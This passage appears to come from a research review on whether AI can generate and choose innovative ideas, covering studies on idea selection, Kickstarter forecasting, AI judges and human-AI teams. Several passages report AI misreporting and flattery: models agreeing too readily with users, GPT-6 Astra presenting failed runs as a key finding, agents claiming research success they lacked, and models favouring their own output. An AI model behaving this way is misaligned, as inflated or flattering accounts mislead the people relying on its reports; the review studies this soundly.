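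Economics shows a similar gap. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich has language models choose a question, gather the data and write the paper. Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, compared 912 of these papers with 41 human-written papers from two leading journals. To judge the ideas separately from their execution, Li reduced each paper to a summary of 120 to 150 words and had two models, trained on past publication decisions, estimate its chance of belonging in the top tier. Human ideas averaged 47% and AI ideas 17%. A third model graded how well each paper carried out its idea. The gap was 2.23 standard deviations for ideas and 0.90 for execution, so Li attributes 71% of the combined gap to ideas.

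That percentage is less reliable than it looks. In the project's own tournament, where a language model compares whole papers, a paper's rank correlated more strongly with its execution (0.40) than with its idea (0.22). Also, 74% of the AI papers used the same research design, compared with only 24% of the human papers. This design compares changes in a group affected by a policy with changes in an unaffected group. The project has its models search for policy changes to study, which favours that design, so the set-up may explain some of the narrowness.

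A larger problem affects both Li's comparison and IdeaTaste. The human ideas had already been screened, because their authors had chosen them over others and, in Li's case, two of the most selective economics journals had accepted the papers. The AI ideas had passed no comparable screen, so they could score lower because AI generates worse ideas or because nobody had picked out the best ones. One of Li's two judges placed about 209 of the AI ideas (23%) and 30 of the human ideas (73%) in the top tier. If even a fraction of those 209 belonged there, a good chooser would have plenty to work with. But only seven of the AI papers beat the median human paper on both idea and execution.

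### Theories that run ahead of the data

In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) make the most ambitious argument for having people generate options, and it does not depend on test scores. They argue that a language model learns from what people have already written, so its output reflects what the written record supports. A new strategy often starts from a belief that the record does not support. Someone has a theory of why something should work and uses that theory to decide which experiments to run and which data to collect.

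Felin and Holweg's main example is powered flight. Around 1900 the evidence was a long series of failures, and eminent scientists doubted that a heavy machine could fly. Anyone forecasting from that evidence would have advised the Wright brothers not to try. But the brothers had a theory that divided the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and they produced the missing data themselves. Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained on everything written up to 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. They argue that it would have put the Earth at the centre of the universe, as most of those texts did.

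Chen and colleagues' results fit this argument fairly well. A model that mostly connects existing lines of work stays close to the record, whereas replacing a part that everyone else accepts requires a reason to think they are wrong.

One reply is that the Galileo example is about which theory a model would rate as true, and a model can list options without rating them as true. Copernicus had published his theory in 1543, so a model trained on texts up to 1633 could have listed it when asked for alternatives, even if it ranked the theory low. On this view, the argument is mainly a warning about letting AI choose among options. Felin and Holweg could answer that listing a theory is easy once somebody has written it down, and that Copernicus did the hard part by devising it.

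The flight example also covers only people who succeeded. Samuel Langley, funded by the US War Department, believed in powered flight as firmly as the Wrights did, and his machine crashed twice in 1903. Most people who hold a theory against the evidence are wrong, and a company can't tell from the Wrights' success how many such theories it should back.

Another reply is that AI no longer has to rely on old text. Zhong and colleagues describe systems that generate ideas, run experiments and write up the results, and say that leading laboratories increasingly use them. Such a system can collect new data to test its ideas, as the Wrights did, but it might not choose to test an idea that contradicts the literature.

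*Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* (Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim, 2024) found that language models could write start-up business plans that evaluators rated about as good as those of entrepreneurs. But Felin and Holweg's claim is about the rare plan that evaluators would reject. The same problem applies to the low marks that reviewers gave to AI research proposals with no human counterpart. Expert reviewers in 1900 would have given the Wright brothers low marks too, so only carrying out such proposals would show whether any of them were worth pursuing.

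## How well do people choose, and does working with AI weaken their choice?

An original idea helps a company only if someone chooses it. Psychologists were studying how well people choose original ideas long before language models existed, and mostly found that people don't do it well. Researchers have only recently begun to ask whether AI makes people choose worse. A large experiment at Procter & Gamble suggests that it might.

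### Students who chose no better than chance

Brainstorming is based on the assumption that a group with more ideas will end up with a better one. Rietzschel tested this with the psychologists Nijstad and Stroebe in a series of experiments reported in *From Quantity to Quality* (2005). In the first, 138 students in Amsterdam, divided into groups of three, came up with ways to improve the teaching of psychology. In some groups, the students talked together and jointly chose their four best ideas. In the others, each student worked alone and chose four from their own list. A trained rater scored every idea's originality and feasibility from 1 to 5.

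Three students working alone produced 57 different ideas between them, while three talking together produced 27. About 13 of the solo workers' ideas were above average in both originality and feasibility, compared with four of the groups'. Yet the solo workers did not choose better ideas. In both arrangements, the favourites were about as original and feasible as the average idea in the pool, so the students could have done as well by choosing at random. The number of good ideas in a pool had almost no correlation with the originality (0.02) or feasibility (0.09) of those chosen, as the selection formula implies for a chooser with zero accuracy. The students seemed unaware of this and rated their satisfaction with the chosen ideas at about 7 out of 9.

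The set-up may explain part of the result, because students who worked alone never saw each other's ideas, so nobody chose from all 57. In an earlier study by Putman and Paulus, described by Rietzschel, people who had worked alone pooled their lists before choosing, and they chose more original ideas than groups that had talked throughout. But Faure ran a similar study and found no such advantage.

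The students may also have had a different goal. On video, many groups spent their discussion complaining about particular courses and teachers. In a follow-up, 30 students chose from lists that others had written, and mostly said they had picked ideas they would like to see carried out. Judged by their own preferences, they may have chosen well. About half had instructions to choose ideas that were both original and feasible. These students reported relying much more on originality, but their choices were no more original than the lists they chose from. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

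On another topic, pairs of students chose ideas that were more feasible than their average idea but less original. Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe concluded in 2010 that the main reason for poor choices was a strong preference for feasible and desirable ideas. Having people cross out weak ideas or rate each one first, to make them consider the whole pool more carefully, did not help. Telling them to choose creative or original ideas made their choices more original, but the chosen ideas scored lower for effectiveness and the choosers were less satisfied. A company that wants originality therefore has to ask for it and should expect to lose some effectiveness.

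When people choose almost at random, raising the average quality of the ideas improves the outcome more than adding ideas does. In the first experiment, pools that were more original on average tended to yield somewhat more original choices (a correlation of 0.32). Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe therefore tried to make the average idea more creative instead of increasing the number of ideas in *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*.

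### Creators, their colleagues and their managers

Professionals have more practice at choosing than students, but they can also misjudge ideas. Berg (2016) asked 339 people in the circus industry to forecast how successful new acts would be, and compared their forecasts with the reactions of more than 13,000 audience members. Creators were poor judges of their own acts' prospects, and so were managers. Creators who judged a colleague's act did best, as Roberto (2016) reports in *Who Judges Creative Ideas Well... and Who Doesn't*. Quartz's *The best judge of your ideas isn’t your boss* adds that managers did no better than people with no circus background.

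Having different people propose and approve, as Fama and Jensen recommend, stops creators from approving their own work. But Berg's result suggests that it can also leave the decision to somebody who no longer makes anything and judges new work poorly. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) quotes Berg's advice against completely separating creators from managers. Giving the decision to a colleague who makes similar acts, but did not make this one, would address both concerns. However, Berg tested only forecasts of audience appeal. Managers also have to consider cost and safety, and may be better at judging those.

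More expertise may not help either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* reports Berg's inference that people who learn more about their field will probably get worse at forecasting the success of new ideas, or at best stay the same. It also describes a 2011 study by Mueller and colleagues in which people overwhelmingly associated creativity with good things but had trouble recognising a creative idea when the decision was uncertain.

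Managers can still improve a choice by restraining the people who proposed the ideas. Earlier research that looked only at finished innovations disagreed about the effect of hierarchy. Centralised control was associated with more new drugs at 57 pharmaceutical companies, but with worse results for new products in banking. In *The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection*, Keum and See (2017) examined generation and selection separately, using a laboratory experiment and a field study of fashion products, some of which depended more on generation and others more on selection. More hierarchy, meaning more managerial oversight, hurt generation but could help selection because it made people less inclined to push their own ideas.

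People who choose from a list of AI-generated ideas may have less reason to push for any of them, because none of the ideas are their own. But someone who has spent an hour refining an idea with a chatbot may well feel that it is theirs.

### Five ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 791 Procter & Gamble professionals, run between May and July 2024. Each spent a day on a real problem from their own business unit. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in a pair, with or without AI. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. People with AI used GPT-4 or, in July, GPT-4o, and received an hour of training.

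Every person or pair wrote down five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Experts then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. Business leaders would see the best proposals, which gave people a reason to try hard. The table compares the scores with those of people who worked alone without AI, in standard deviations of that group's scores.

| Who did the work | Number of proposals | Quality | Share in the top tenth |
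|---|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| A pair, no AI | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| A pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 higher than pairs without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Only pairs with AI were clearly more likely to reach the top tenth than people working alone without AI.

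AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague would otherwise bring. Among employees who rarely developed new products, working in a pair added almost nothing (0.02), while giving one person AI added 0.32. Without AI, people from research and development proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff proposed more market-oriented ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. People with AI also wrote longer proposals, about 890 words compared with 380 for people working alone without it. Length probably doesn't explain the higher scores, because longer proposals did not score better among people without AI.

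The participants had recorded all five of their ideas, so Dell'Acqua and colleagues could check how often they chose the best one. Pairs without AI chose it about 50% of the time, and individuals and pairs working with AI about 37% of the time. A random pick would succeed 20% of the time, so both groups chose much better than chance, unlike Rietzschel's students. The participants were professionals working on their own products and probably had a clearer idea of what the company wanted.

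The ideas that AI users chose were still better than those chosen by people without AI. AI raised the average quality of the five ideas, while the gap between the best and the worst stayed about the same, and this improvement outweighed the effect of choosing less accurately. Having only five ideas also reduced that effect, because accuracy matters less with five ideas than with a hundred. But by fixing the number at five, the researchers ruled out the advantage that AI would have gained from producing more ideas.

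The drop from 50% to 37% is also uncertain. If the 37% applies to the 126 pairs with AI, the margin of error for the comparison with the 115 pairs without it is about 12 percentage points, so the true drop could be close to zero or as large as 25 points.

### Did AI change the chooser or the pool?

Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest several reasons why people using AI might make worse choices. Language models tend to agree with their users, which may have made people too sure of first ideas that a human colleague would have objected to. People may make less effort when they can rely on AI. They may also know an idea less well if they did not work it out themselves, and so find it harder to criticise.

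The experiment did not test any of these explanations, but some of its other results are relevant. AI users were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their proposals to place in the top tenth, which suggests that flattery had not made them overconfident. But that question was about the finished proposal, so flattery could still have made them too attached to one of their five ideas. Unfamiliarity fits the evidence somewhat better, because in many of the final proposals more than 75% of the sentences came from the AI almost unchanged. Some of these participants may nevertheless have questioned and steered the AI closely.

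A more basic problem is that giving people AI changed both the choosers and the ideas they chose from. The AI-assisted ideas may have been harder to tell apart, perhaps because they were all equally well written. The gap between the best and worst ideas did not change, which counts against this, but the second-best idea could still have been closer to the best. To separate the two effects, researchers could give lists made with and without AI to new judges who had not worked on either. If the new judges chose equally well from both, it would mean that using AI had weakened the original choices. If they chose less well from the AI-assisted lists, it would mean that the lists themselves were harder to choose from.

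It is also unclear how the participants chose. The researchers' prompts included one for having the AI draft 20 ideas and another for having it pick and rank the ten best, but only 38% of participants with AI used any of these prompts. Anyone who cut a long AI list down to five had already made a choice that the 37% does not cover. Others may have chosen without consulting the AI, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out, so the figure is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 itself would have chosen.

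Newer models would probably give people better ideas to choose from than GPT-4 did. De Freitas and colleagues distinguish limits on innovation that should ease as AI improves from those that come from lasting human constraints. If people choose badly because they prefer familiar ideas, or because they stop arguing with an agreeable assistant, giving them better ideas will not solve the problem.

### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

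The Procter & Gamble scores were for ideas and proposals on paper, and the researchers could not observe how any resulting product did. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one research idea about how to prompt language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and human experts 19. Each researcher chose a topic, received an idea at random and did not know who had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper on the results.

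Experts had already scored the ideas on paper. Another 58 reviewers from a similar group then scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

| Measure | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
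| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost about two points overall, while the human ideas lost 0.6. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures, and their lead disappeared.

The study by Si and colleagues is good evidence that the AI ideas were overrated on paper, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better. When Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher for excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, though not for novelty. But each project had four or five reviews, and these are not independent evidence about AI's ideas in general. If one experiment failed by bad luck, every reviewer of that project saw the same failure. Si and colleagues also ran a safer analysis, in which they averaged the reviews for each project and compared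 the 43 ideas, and found no significant differences.

Differences in how people carried out the ideas explain little of the drop. Researchers spent fewer hours on the AI ideas, 94 on average compared with 113, but reviewers gave both sets of projects nearly the same marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. Six of the AI ideas called for people to evaluate the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusion.

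The reviewers' comments suggest a likelier explanation. When they had only the idea, reviewers often assumed the method would work, and one admitted the outcome was "pretty hard to predict". With the results, they could see when a method barely improved on a simple alternative, needed too many resources to run or lacked a proper comparison.

Ideas' scores on paper mostly correlated weakly with their scores after the work was done. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was moderately negative, so those that looked most exciting on paper tended to score lower afterward. A company that screens a mixed pool on paper could therefore choose too many of the AI's ideas. The same problem could affect GPT-4's lead over MBA students in purchase intent, because the potential buyers rated descriptions of products that nobody had made. However, Si and colleagues tested only one narrow kind of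 research, with a model from 2024, and their final measure was also expert opinion. It may also be easier to judge a kitchen gadget's prospects from a description than an experiment's.

### The same judges three weeks later

Experts also disagree with themselves, which further weakens their opinion as a standard. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, a researcher rated six AI ideas and one human idea taken from a recent paper in their field. The human idea was the same both times, though the researchers did not know it would return.

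The two ratings of the repeated idea had a reliability of 0.586, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. This may overstate how consistently people rank ideas, because each researcher re-rated a different idea, so part of the consistency comes from lenient raters staying lenient. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the person had changed their mind.

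The evidence that judgement shifts in one direction is weak, although the paper's title says that judgement drifts. Ratings of the repeated idea rose by an average of 0.44 points, which could be due to chance. The importance researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change detectably. There is clearer evidence that the same person can give the same idea quite different scores.

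Zhang and colleagues then showed how this can mislead developers of AI. They tuned an AI judge to match the first round of ratings and used it to select the AI ideas for the second round. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the score for the repeated idea, which was unchanged, rose by more. After the researchers subtracted each person's change on that idea, the new set scored 0.16 points lower than the first, with a margin of error of about 0.6 points. They conclude that the improvement was temporary. A more cautious reading is that the study was too small to tell whether tuning helped, especially with only one repeated idea per person to correct for the shift.

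Inconsistent ratings also limit how accurate any judge can appear. When ratings have a reliability of 0.586, a judge who knew an expert's settled opinion exactly would still correlate at only about 0.77 (the square root of 0.586) with a single rating from that expert. An AI judge that reaches 0.6 is therefore about 0.17 below the maximum, rather than 0.4.

Zhang and colleagues recommend including some of the same ideas in every round of ratings, so that researchers don't mistake a change in the raters for a change in the ideas.

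## Can AI choose better than people?

Researchers test AI's judgement in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some measure how closely an AI agrees with experts, while others check whether it predicted the actual outcome. Experts' ratings shift from one occasion to the next, so an AI that matches them has not necessarily chosen well.

We can learn little about an AI's accuracy from its agreement with experts alone. Suppose a panel's scores for student products have a correlation of 0.45 with the products' eventual profit, and an AI's scores have a correlation of 0.59 with the panel's. The correlation between the AI's scores and profit could then be anywhere from −0.46 to 0.99. If the AI has only learned to imitate the panel, that correlation is 0.59 × 0.45, or about 0.27, so it predicts profit less accurately than the panel does. If it disagrees with the panel mainly where the panel is wrong,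 it could be far more accurate.

In 2024, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim found a correlation of 0.52 between language models' and venture capitalists' ratings of start-up pitches. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, a later paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, points out that such agreement may only mean that models and investors share the same biases. It therefore compares people and AI on a real outcome.

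### Thirty ventures on Kickstarter

Kickstarter is a website where people fund products that inventors have yet to bring to market. At the end of October 2025, the researchers selected 30 American technology projects that were still raising money, each with a goal of at least $10,000. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended, so that data could not have included the results. The researchers also published the predictions before anyone knew the outcomes.

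Everyone worked from the same summaries, which GPT-5 wrote. Each summary described a campaign's product, team, main features and risks in about 500 words, and left out the project's name, the money raised so far and comments from backers.

About 20 models compared each of the 30 projects with every other one, in both orders, which made 870 comparisons per model. For each pair, the model wrote an analysis and then named the project it expected to raise more money. It ranked the projects by how many comparisons they won. A group of 346 managers shared the same 870 comparisons, with three pairs each, producing one joint ranking. Three investors each ranked all the projects on paper and on camera, without AI. They were all students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme, with experience in fields such as venture capital.

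The table compares their rankings with the money the projects eventually raised. The last column shows how much a judge's top five projects raised, as a share of what the five most successful projects raised.

| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (the best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| The best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
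| 346 managers together | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| The weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

With only 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.31 could be luck, so neither the managers nor the weakest investor ranked the projects detectably better than chance. Most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, and the average across 19 models was 0.51, above the best investor's score, so AI's lead doesn't depend on one model's lucky result.

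The paper's results section gives the best investor's accuracy on pairs as 67%, but its introduction and discussion give about 60%. The 67% figure is more likely, because a rank correlation of 0.45 usually goes with about 65% of pairs in the right order. That would make the best model's lead about 12 percentage points rather than 19.

That lead is also less certain than the lead over the managers. If Gemini and the best investor were equally good, a gap this large would turn up about 6% of the time. Gemini was the best of about 20 models, so by the optimizer's curse its 0.74 probably overstates its ability. The best investor's score is probably inflated too, but less so, because that investor was the best of only three.

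The managers scored 85% despite a correlation of only 0.19 because a few hits raised most of the money. The five most successful projects raised about 88% of the total, and the biggest raised $481,926, about 41% of the five projects' combined total. A judge who missed the biggest project could have scored at most about 72%, even by picking the other four hits, because the remaining 25 projects together raised only 13% as much as the top five. The last column therefore mostly reflects whether judges picked one or two hits, which is too little evidence to conclude that managers are better than investors at finding them. But it does illustrate how a judge can rank ordinary projects badly and still make a profitable choice.

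Combining rankings brought no clear gain. The best investor and the best model together scored 0.67, less than the model alone, and all the models together also did worse than the best one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini together reached 0.77, a small improvement that could be due to chance. These scores came from averaging finished rankings, so no investor or model could influence another's ranking.

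### How far the Kickstarter result carries

The researchers repeated the test on 26 other Kickstarter projects, using only the models. The correlations were slightly lower. Models that had done well the first time tended to do well again, with a correlation of 0.54 between the two sets of results. Gemini 2.5 Pro and some of the GPT-5 models were among the strongest both times, which suggests real skill, but a model's exact rank in one test only roughly predicts its rank in the next.

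General ability was a poor guide to which model would do well. The smallest Gemma model beat the largest, and the Claude models came near the bottom of the AI ranking, although they were among the best on most other tests. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that need several steps of reasoning, were the best predictor, but they accounted for only about a third of the variation between models. A company that wants AI to choose should therefore test several models on decisions like its own.

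The human side of the comparison was fairly weak. The managers came from an online panel and earned $7.50 each, plus a small chance of a bonus. Three investors are too few to represent their profession, and nobody knows who the best human judges of such projects are. The AI results are also dated, since stronger models have replaced every model the researchers tested.

The summaries also favored the models. Kickstarter backers see photographs, videos and prices, and an investor would normally want to meet the founder. The researchers left all of this out so that everyone had the same information. That makes the comparison fair in one sense, but it doesn't show whether people or models would choose better if people had the information they normally rely on.

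The projects were also close to their deadlines, so the judges were predicting the near future. Money raised is only a rough sign of success, because a project can attract thousands of backers and then fail to deliver. The researchers accept that Felin and Holweg's objection may hold for other decisions. Judging a gadget from a description may depend mostly on familiar patterns, while judging a new kind of business in a new industry may require a theory that nobody has written down.

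### Forecasting against professionals

Forecasting contests also score people and AI on what happens, and they cover a wider range of questions than crowdfunding. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly pits a team of professional forecasters against a team of bots built on language models. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. This is effectively a tie, because a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good.

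The bots trailed by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026. Nearly all the improvement came within a year, so a company that ruled out AI judgement because of a test in early 2025 should probably run the test again.

The best people still outperformed the best bots individually. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots for the team also mattered. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, much like the Kickstarter pool that did worse than its best member.

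Other contests have had similar results. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people, but he changed his mind a year later. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents have probably matched skilled forecasters on ForecastBench, another public test. De Neufville has an interest in the matter because he works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest results don't depend on his opinion. When he wrote in August, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AI systems finished first and second in September, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026).

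Forecasting is only part of choosing. A company deciding whether to make the convertible shoe needs to know how many it would sell at a given price, and a good forecaster can help with that. But on Metaculus, somebody has already worded the questions to have a definite answer, while the company has to work out which questions to ask. The company's own effort after the decision will also change the answer.

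### Agreement with experts

Other studies test only whether AI agrees with experts. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates ideas for AI research. Three experts scored 72 of the ideas on qualities such as importance, novelty and soundness, without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average. Scores from GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59, and those from Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, at 0.43.

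With 72 ideas, the difference between 0.57 and 0.59 is too small to be meaningful, and the comparison may also favour the model. If the 0.59 is a correlation with the average of the three experts, the model had an easier target, because averaging removes some of each expert's errors. An expert measured against the average of the other two would score about 0.64. Even so, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts nearly as well as they agreed with each other.

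Soundness, or whether the argument for an idea holds together, was the exception. The experts agreed least about it, and GPT-6 Astra agreed with them less than they did with each other. Another test by Liu and colleagues suggests a reason. When they expanded short descriptions into detailed plans without changing the core idea, AI judges' average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5 for one version of the system, while the importance score fell slightly. The judges were partly rewarding detail, which AI can easily add to any idea.

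Older models did less well on a similar task. For *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 one-page research proposals, a first draft and a revision from each of 35 student teams. Human reviewers and four models scored the proposals and ranked those that addressed the same question. The table compares three of the judges with the human panel's average.

| Judge | Average distance from the panel's score (5-point scale) | Rank correlation with the panel | Same favourite as the panel |
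|---|---|---|---|
| One human reviewer | 0.57 | 0.61 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | 0.07 | 30% |

GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the panel's than a typical reviewer's were, but it was worse at ranking the proposals. Qwen's scores were about as close as a person's, but its rankings were almost worthless. This can happen when a judge gives every proposal a score near the usual average, which keeps the errors small but makes the choice nearly random. A company that has to pick one proposal should therefore evaluate an AI judge by how well it ranks options, not by how accurate its scores are on average. The human figures are probably somewhat too high, since the panel average seems to include each reviewer's own scores.

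The way people set up an AI judge can matter as much as the model. *InnoEval* (Qiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on research ideas from papers submitted to two leading AI conferences, using the conferences' decisions as the standard. With a simple prompt, a model ranked 47% of the easier pairs of ideas and 41% of the harder ones correctly, which is no better than chance. The paper's own system first searches for related papers, web pages and code, then has five simulated reviewers with different backgrounds assess each idea. It ranked 81% of the easier pairs and 63% of the harder ones correctly. It also picked the best idea from a group 65% of the time, compared with 37% for the simple prompt.

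Developers can also train a model to agree with experts. Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, had models rate how innovative software updates were and how original the suggestions in product reviews were. Their ratings came closest to the experts' ratings after further training on examples that experts had labelled. Such a model could be very useful to a company that trusts its experts and has 10,000 suggestions for them to read, but it would also reproduce the experts' mistakes on that scale.

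### When the model judges its own work

The evidence looks worse for AI when models have to do a whole piece of work and judge its quality themselves. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability, all fell short of that standard.

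Several of the faults Hong describes are in how models choose. In research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt, so they had no alternatives to choose from. They struggled to pick out the key findings from their results. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same tests, in which the two leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the requirements on average. Both sometimes had plenty of material but chose badly what to emphasise. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow, but it made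 a graphic with so much information that it was hard to read, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple chart.

Models can also overrate their research results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The agents' best attempts achieved at most 15% of the human method's improvement. Owen and Bye answer their title's question with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

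Using more capable models may not reduce AI's bias towards its own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which the more capable models were no less biased and greater capability could make the bias worse.

A related bias may affect work that people have done with AI's help. In the study of student proposals, some teams had worked with AI and others had not. The human panel gave both groups the same average score, 3.605 out of 5, but GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.13 points higher than the others. The gap between GPT-4.1 and the panel was largest for how widely an idea could apply, where GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted proposals 0.35 points higher and the panel scored them 0.16 points lower. This evidence is weak, because the two groups worked on the same question in only one case out of 20, and the overall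 disagreement between GPT-4.1 and the panel could be due to chance.

### Why AI does well on some choices and badly on others

One possible explanation is how the options were presented. On Kickstarter, the models compared summaries with the same length and headings, and Metaculus gave the bots precise questions. At Epoch, the models had to find the relevant material and decide which results mattered. Models may be good at comparing options that somebody has laid out side by side, but poor at working out what to compare. The large improvement in Qiao and colleagues' system fits this explanation, since the system gave the judge evidence. But it also added reviewers, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the evidence.

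A company could therefore get better choices from AI by first writing up every option in the same format. But whoever writes the summaries does part of the selecting. A 500-word description of the convertible shoe might leave out the detail that would make students want it.

AI may also be better at predicting market outcomes than other kinds. The money that a Kickstarter project raises reflects the decisions of many ordinary buyers, and language models have learned from text by a vast number of ordinary people, so they may be good at predicting what the average buyer will like. The success of a company takeover, by contrast, depends partly on whether the two workforces can work together. The Kickstarter researchers specifically mention that their test did not cover this kind of decision. Managers may know things about their own staff that no document contains, so AI's advantage could shrink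 or disappear.

Finally, it matters whether the judge also wrote the options. Strangers had devised the Kickstarter ventures, so no model was judging its own proposals. Suppose a model scores its own ideas too high by half a standard deviation. If it compares one of its ideas with an equally good human one, it will pick its own about 64% of the time. If it wrote every idea in the pool, the same bias won't change the ranking, because it raises every score equally. GPT-6 Astra did well in Liu and colleagues' test, but it had generated all 72 ideas, so the test could not show whether it would judge other people's ideas fairly.

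Using a second company's model as the judge should help with a mixed pool, but perhaps won't fully solve the problem. Models from different companies often generate similar ideas, and they may also rate similar ones highly.

The Kickstarter and Epoch tests differ in all these ways, so we can't tell from them which difference matters most. Kickstarter backers also decided which ventures succeeded, while Epoch's staff decided what counted as good work, so Epoch's test is closer to a measure of agreement with experts. A model could fall short of the staff's standard and still predict sales better than they do.

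A company can run its own version of the Kickstarter test if it has records of past choices. It would write up the options in a common format, remove the names and have its managers and several models rank them. The results must have come in after the models' training data ended, and the managers must not already know them. But the test can't show whether AI would have chosen a good idea that the managers rejected, because rejected ideas have no results.

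## Does a person and an AI choosing together do better than either alone?

A company that doesn't know whether its managers or its AI choose better can use both. Usually, a manager sees the AI's recommendation and then makes the decision. Researchers call the result augmentation if the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy if it does better than either the person or the AI alone. If a pair achieves augmentation without synergy, the company would have done at least as well by leaving the choice to the AI.

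### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the differences in performance, measured in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

| Person and AI together, compared with | Hedges' g | 95% range |
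|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI's help than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came from decision tasks, which supplied about 85% of the results and had participants choose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, which asked for open-ended work such as writing, the pair did slightly better than either alone. That gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is probably real.

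Choosing a product from a pool is a decision task by this definition, but many of the tasks that researchers tested had a correct answer, such as whether a hotel review was fake. Nobody can look up whether the convertible shoe was the right choice. Most of the experiments also predate the wide use of language models.

The average is a poor forecast for any one company, because almost all the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments. Whether the person or the AI was better alone explained much more of that variation than several features that researchers had studied closely. Neither explanations from the AI nor reports of its confidence made a detectable difference.

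The comparison with the better partner is slightly biased against the pair. For each experiment, Vaccaro and colleagues used whichever partner had the higher average, and the higher of two noisy averages tends to be an overestimate (the optimizer's curse). This bias would lower both of the last two figures in the table, so it can't explain why one is positive and the other negative.

### Who is right when they disagree

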